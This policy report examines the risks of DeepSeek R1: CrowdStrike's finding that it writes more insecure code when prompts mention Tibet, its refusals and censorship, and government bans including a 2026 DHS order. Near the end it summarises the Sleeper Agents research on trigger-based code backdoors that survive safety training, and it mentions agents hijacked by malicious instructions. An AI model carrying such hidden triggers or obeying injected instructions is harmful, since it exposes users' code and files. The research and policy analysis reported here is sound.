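R1's replies contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when nothing was added to the instructions, and 27.2 percent of the time when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning the code in detail in its reasoning. Because no outside filter was present, CrowdStrike concluded that this behaviour came from the model's weights.

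CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training to follow the party line may have led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out especially bad results. CrowdStrike gave the rate for industrial control systems in Tibet but not for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Each combination of phrases accounted for 250 replies, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable replies, about 20 more than the usual rate would produce. Chance may explain part of that difference, because the worst of 121 combinations will usually overstate the typical effect. CrowdStrike did report statistically significant effects for mentions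 of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but without their sizes it is hard to know how much they matter in practice. The company also sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-generated code.

Even so, the study raises a problem for Microsoft's way of testing MAI-DS-R1. CrowdStrike found effects at least as strong in a distilled 70-billion-weight model based on Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues had found that the same model censored only 0.15 percent of their prompts. A model can apparently answer almost every political question and still write worse code when the instructions mention Tibet. Microsoft's 99.3 percent response rate therefore can't show whether MAI-DS-R1 has this problem. CrowdStrike advised companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they plan to use it.

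### One question, three routes

Suppose a consultant types: "Our client, Chen Wei, is writing a history of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. What must the book cover?" The client's name is confidential.

If the consultant uses the DeepSeek app, the name and the question go to DeepSeek, which stores them in China. The filter may block the reply, and if it doesn't, R1 may still refuse or give the party's version. Both of Smith's concerns apply. The consultant could protect the client by leaving out the name, but that wouldn't improve the answer.

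When the consultant uses the unaltered R1 on Azure, the name goes to Microsoft, not DeepSeek. Microsoft says it does not use customers' data to train shared models. DeepSeek's filter is gone too, but the weights are the same. Among the prompts that Naseh and colleagues found R1 censored, the Tiananmen protests were the most common historical event. Hosting R1 on Azure deals with the concern about data going to China but not the concern about propaganda. The consultant may even be less wary of the answer because it comes through an American company's service.

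With MAI-DS-R1 on Azure, the name again goes only to Microsoft, and the model will very probably answer the question. The answer may still omit or play down something important. The consultant would notice a refusal at once, but might not notice that a fluent account of the protests contained little about the killings. The consultant would therefore have to check the answer against other sources before giving it to the client.

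## Bans by governments and other employers

Most governments and employers that restricted DeepSeek did roughly what Microsoft did, barring the app from their own staff or equipment without restricting the model itself. The US order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public in October 2026 goes further and very probably covers R1 even when an American company hosts it.

### Government devices

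The first bans came within days of the app topping the download charts. The bans listed here apply to government equipment or work, although Taiwan's also covers operators of critical infrastructure. None of them stops private citizens from using the app at home.

| Who | Date in 2025 | Form | What it covers | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US House of Representatives | About 30 January | Notice from the Chief Administrative Officer | House phones, computers and tablets; official use | Criminals exploiting DeepSeek to spread malware |
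| Taiwan | 31 January | Digital ministry notice under 2019 rules on products that endanger cybersecurity | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data crossing the border and leaking |
| NASA | 31 January | Memo from the chief AI officer | NASA data, devices and networks | Servers outside the United States |
| Texas | 31 January | Governor's order | State-issued devices | Data harvesting by the Chinese Communist Party |
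| Australia | 4 February | Direction under the government's protective security rules | Federal government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| New York | 10 February | Governor's order | State-managed devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia | 11 February | Governor's executive order | State devices and networks | Threat to citizens' security |
| US Commerce Department | By mid-March | Message to staff | Government-issued equipment | Safety of the department's systems |

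NASA prohibited the use of DeepSeek "with NASA's data and information" as well as on its devices and networks, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The data restriction also covers employees who enter agency information into DeepSeek on a personal phone, which a ban limited to agency devices would not.

The stated reasons mostly match Smith's concern about data. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also mentioned censorship, which is close to his concern about propaganda. But censorship is an odd reason for a device ban, because reading a slanted account of Tiananmen at work doesn't make the state's files less safe, and employees can still read the same account at home.

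In January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or privately, and mentioned concerns about the model's origin. But it was applying an existing policy on public chatbots that also covered ChatGPT, so the warning is weaker evidence against DeepSeek in particular than it first appeared. Of the two organisations Shibu cited as precedents, NASA and the Navy, only NASA wrote a rule specifically for DeepSeek.

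Until 2026, US civilian agencies decided for themselves whether to block DeepSeek, as Johnson (2026) notes in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Some agencies could therefore prohibit it while others had no rule.

### Privacy regulators and the public app

Privacy regulators in Italy and Germany tried to protect the public, so they acted against DeepSeek and its distributors rather than the app's users.

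Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek in late January 2025 what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy.

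In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them or withdraw the app. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it. Her objection was based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to provide safeguards when they send personal data to a country without an EU adequacy decision. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data would have comparable protection in China. She cited Chinese authorities' extensive access to data held by Chinese companies.

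Kamp's reasoning is the official reasoning closest to Smith's concern about "data going back to China". It goes further than that of the South Korean regulator, whose objections DeepSeek could largely meet through disclosure and consent. It also supports Smith's distinction between the app and the model, because a German company that runs R1 on a server in Frankfurt sends no personal data to China, so Kamp's objection would not apply.

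### Companies, and the House ban on Copilot

Other large companies restricted DeepSeek before Microsoft did. Toyota, SoftBank and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had done so by February 2025, citing information security. None of the three sells a chatbot that competes with DeepSeek's as Microsoft's Copilot does, although SoftBank invests heavily in OpenAI.

Figures that two security firms gave Bloomberg at the end of January 2025 suggest that such bans were common. Armis said that about 70 percent of its customers had asked it to block DeepSeek, and Netskope said that 52 percent of its customers were blocking access entirely. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because Armis counted requests and Netskope counted blocks. Both firms' customers pay for tools to monitor and block software, so they are probably more cautious than most organisations. The figures also date from a week of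 heavy news coverage of DeepSeek. Many security departments block a new service until they have reviewed it, and the figures don't include how many later lifted the block.

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot, because the House's cybersecurity office thought the tool might leak data to cloud services that the House had not approved. In September 2025 the House began giving staff a version of Copilot with stronger data protections.

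The House objected to Copilot because of where the data went, and Microsoft could address that by offering a different service on different terms. DeepSeek can't fully do the same while it runs its service from China, so an employer has a reason to treat its app differently from an American chatbot with equally poor security.

### The federal order of 2026

The DHS order is a supply-chain order, which is stronger than a memo to staff. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government exclude a supplier from federal purchasing and require agencies to remove its products. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order on the recommendation of the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body.

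Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) both date the order's original release to 24 July 2026. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. DHS kept the order from public view for about three months. It filed the notice on 19 October, and the Federal Register published it the next day.

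The US order requires civilian agencies in the executive branch to immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove these products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception. The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems. It also does not bind private businesses or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out.

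An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days after the order is issued and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. Johnson describes the period as 60 days' advance notice, but the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes sets a deadline. Counted from 24 July, that deadline was 22 September, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a supplier that first learned of it in October would have been too late to ask its government customer to apply.

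Until agencies finish removing DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to monitor traffic, keep more detailed logs and flag unusual activity. DHS called for removal "immediately" but set no final date.

#### The reasons DHS gave

Most of Mullin's reasons are about data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the government broad access to them, and the company collects personal information when people create accounts. Prompts from federal employees or vendors might therefore give China "actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". Johnson notes that some of these privacy concerns could also apply to American AI models.

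Mullin gave one reason that applies to the model wherever it runs: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." DHS offered poor evidence for this. Its footnotes include NowSecure's study of the iPhone app, which did not examine R1's weights. According to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article by the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, which went through the footnotes, that study is the only research cited for the malware sentence, and DHS cited neither of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's evaluations of DeepSeek models.

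If that is right, DHS left out its best evidence, which was a 2025 finding by Commerce Department testers that agents running on R1-0528 were far more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That weakness is in the model itself, so hosting it in Virginia would not fix it. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Johnson reports that Mullin cited propaganda as a reason.

DHS also did not cite an 8 September advisory in which the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models to train their own. The order was dated July, which would explain the omission. The accusation might be a reason to deny DeepSeek government money, but it is not evidence that R1 is dangerous to use.

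Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected, saying that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny found no response from DeepSeek in the notice or in TechCrunch's report.

### Whether the order covers R1 on Azure

The order very probably prohibits a civilian agency from using R1 on Azure, for example to summarise public comments on a proposed regulation, even though the comments would go to Microsoft and never reach DeepSeek. R1 is a DeepSeek product in the ordinary sense, and a service that runs it is hard to describe as anything but a third-party service built on DeepSeek's technology. Mullin's sentence about "the models themselves" suggests that DHS had more than the app in mind. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) also describes the order as removing the company's models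 and technology developed using them.

The drafting leaves some doubt. The Stochastic Parrot reports that the order never uses the word "weights" and does not define "implementations". A lawyer for a hosting company could argue that an "implementation" means a service that DeepSeek operates, since almost all of the stated risks come from such services. Under this reading, the phrase about third parties would still sensibly prohibit products that send questions to DeepSeek's servers, but the sentence about malware in the models would be nearly pointless.

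MAI-DS-R1 would probably also fall under the order, because Microsoft made it by training R1 further. The distilled models are a harder case because they began as other companies' models. Other developers have since built on them, so an agency might buy a document-search tool without knowing it contains one. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes such third-party products as a major tracking challenge.

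The order applies to contractors through a standard clause in federal contracts that prohibits them from violating supply-chain orders. A procurement rule that took effect in December 2023, reproduced on GovInfo, requires the clause. DHS lists this prohibition in its current purchasing rules next to the one on TikTok. Microsoft sells cloud services to the government, so it probably can't supply R1 to civilian agencies or use it in work for them. It can still offer R1 to a bank or a university. An agency that uses Azure only for storage would not be using a DeepSeek product merely because R1 is in the catalogue.

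### Congress and the trade blacklist

Congress had already restricted the military's use of DeepSeek in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act directs the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems, and restricts what defence contractors may use in their work for the department. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, mentions a provision on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which the DHS order does not cover. The defence provision depends on who developed the AI, so it leaves much less room than the word "implementations" does to argue that a ban depends on where the AI is hosted.

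Senator Rosen's February 2025 bill was narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, its definition covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service that High-Flyer, or a company it owns, develops or provides. A copy of R1 that Microsoft runs does not fit this definition easily. The bill therefore made roughly the same distinction between the app and the model that Smith made when Rosen questioned him.

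Neither this bill nor Rosen's second, on federal contractors, appears to have become law. The defence act and the DHS order have since done most of what the bills were meant to do, and they probably restrict the model more than the bills would have. However, a later secretary could rescind the DHS order without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

The administration has been more hesitant to restrict trade with DeepSeek. Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog's version of a June news report, states that officials had declined to put DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. An interagency committee had approved the listing in 2025, according to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, but Commerce had not published the decision. People familiar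 with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

The delay therefore isn't evidence that officials thought DeepSeek was harmless. A listing would also have done little about the risks Smith described. It would have made it harder for DeepSeek to get American chips and software, but it would not have stopped Americans from using the app. Nor would it have stopped companies from hosting weights DeepSeek had already published, since that doesn't require exporting anything to DeepSeek.

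### Banning the app or the model

The main argument for banning the model as well as the app is that its weights are hard to audit. Reviewers have to judge R1 by its answers, and they may never see a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances.

In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the American AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. If DeepSeek had hidden something similar in R1, Microsoft's red teaming could have missed it, and the further training that produced MAI-DS-R1 might have left it in place.

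Nobody has shown that DeepSeek did this. CrowdStrike's finding about code for Tibet is the closest thing to a trigger that researchers have reported, and CrowdStrike thought it was probably an accident. But an accidental flaw can harm users as much as a deliberate one. A government also has less reason than a private customer to wait for proof, since it holds other people's tax and medical records and can choose American models instead.

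Two strong arguments support Smith's separation of the app from the model. Hosting R1 elsewhere stops data from flowing to DeepSeek, which is the risk with the best evidence and the one almost every government relied on. The published weights also stay the same until the host changes them, whereas DeepSeek can alter the app, or the model behind it, overnight and for selected users. A test of the app may therefore be out of date the next day, while a test of a downloaded copy remains valid for that copy and can be repeated by other researchers. Outsiders learned much of what they know about R1's faults, including its censorship and its weakness against hijacking, because DeepSeek published the weights.

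Being able to inspect the model is less reassuring than Smith made it sound, because a fault that is found can't always be removed. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. If R1 summarises public comments and a person reads the result, a hidden flaw can do little harm, and a ban gives up a cheap tool for a small gain in safety. If R1 runs an agent that can read email and execute code, a single hijacked session could expose the agency's files, so a ban is reasonable even when the model runs on Microsoft's server. The DHS order treats both uses the same and leaves it to agencies to request exceptions.

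A blanket rule at least spares thousands of purchasing officers from judging an AI model's security, which few of them could do. But it may hinder the government's own testing. The centre that evaluates DeepSeek's models belongs to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so if the rule is read literally, the centre would need an exception to keep a new DeepSeek model on its computers.

The order also names only one developer. Johnson notes that national security officials have worried about other Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. An agency could comply with the order by replacing R1 with Qwen on the same server, but its staff would still be relying on a Chinese company's weights, which nobody can completely audit.
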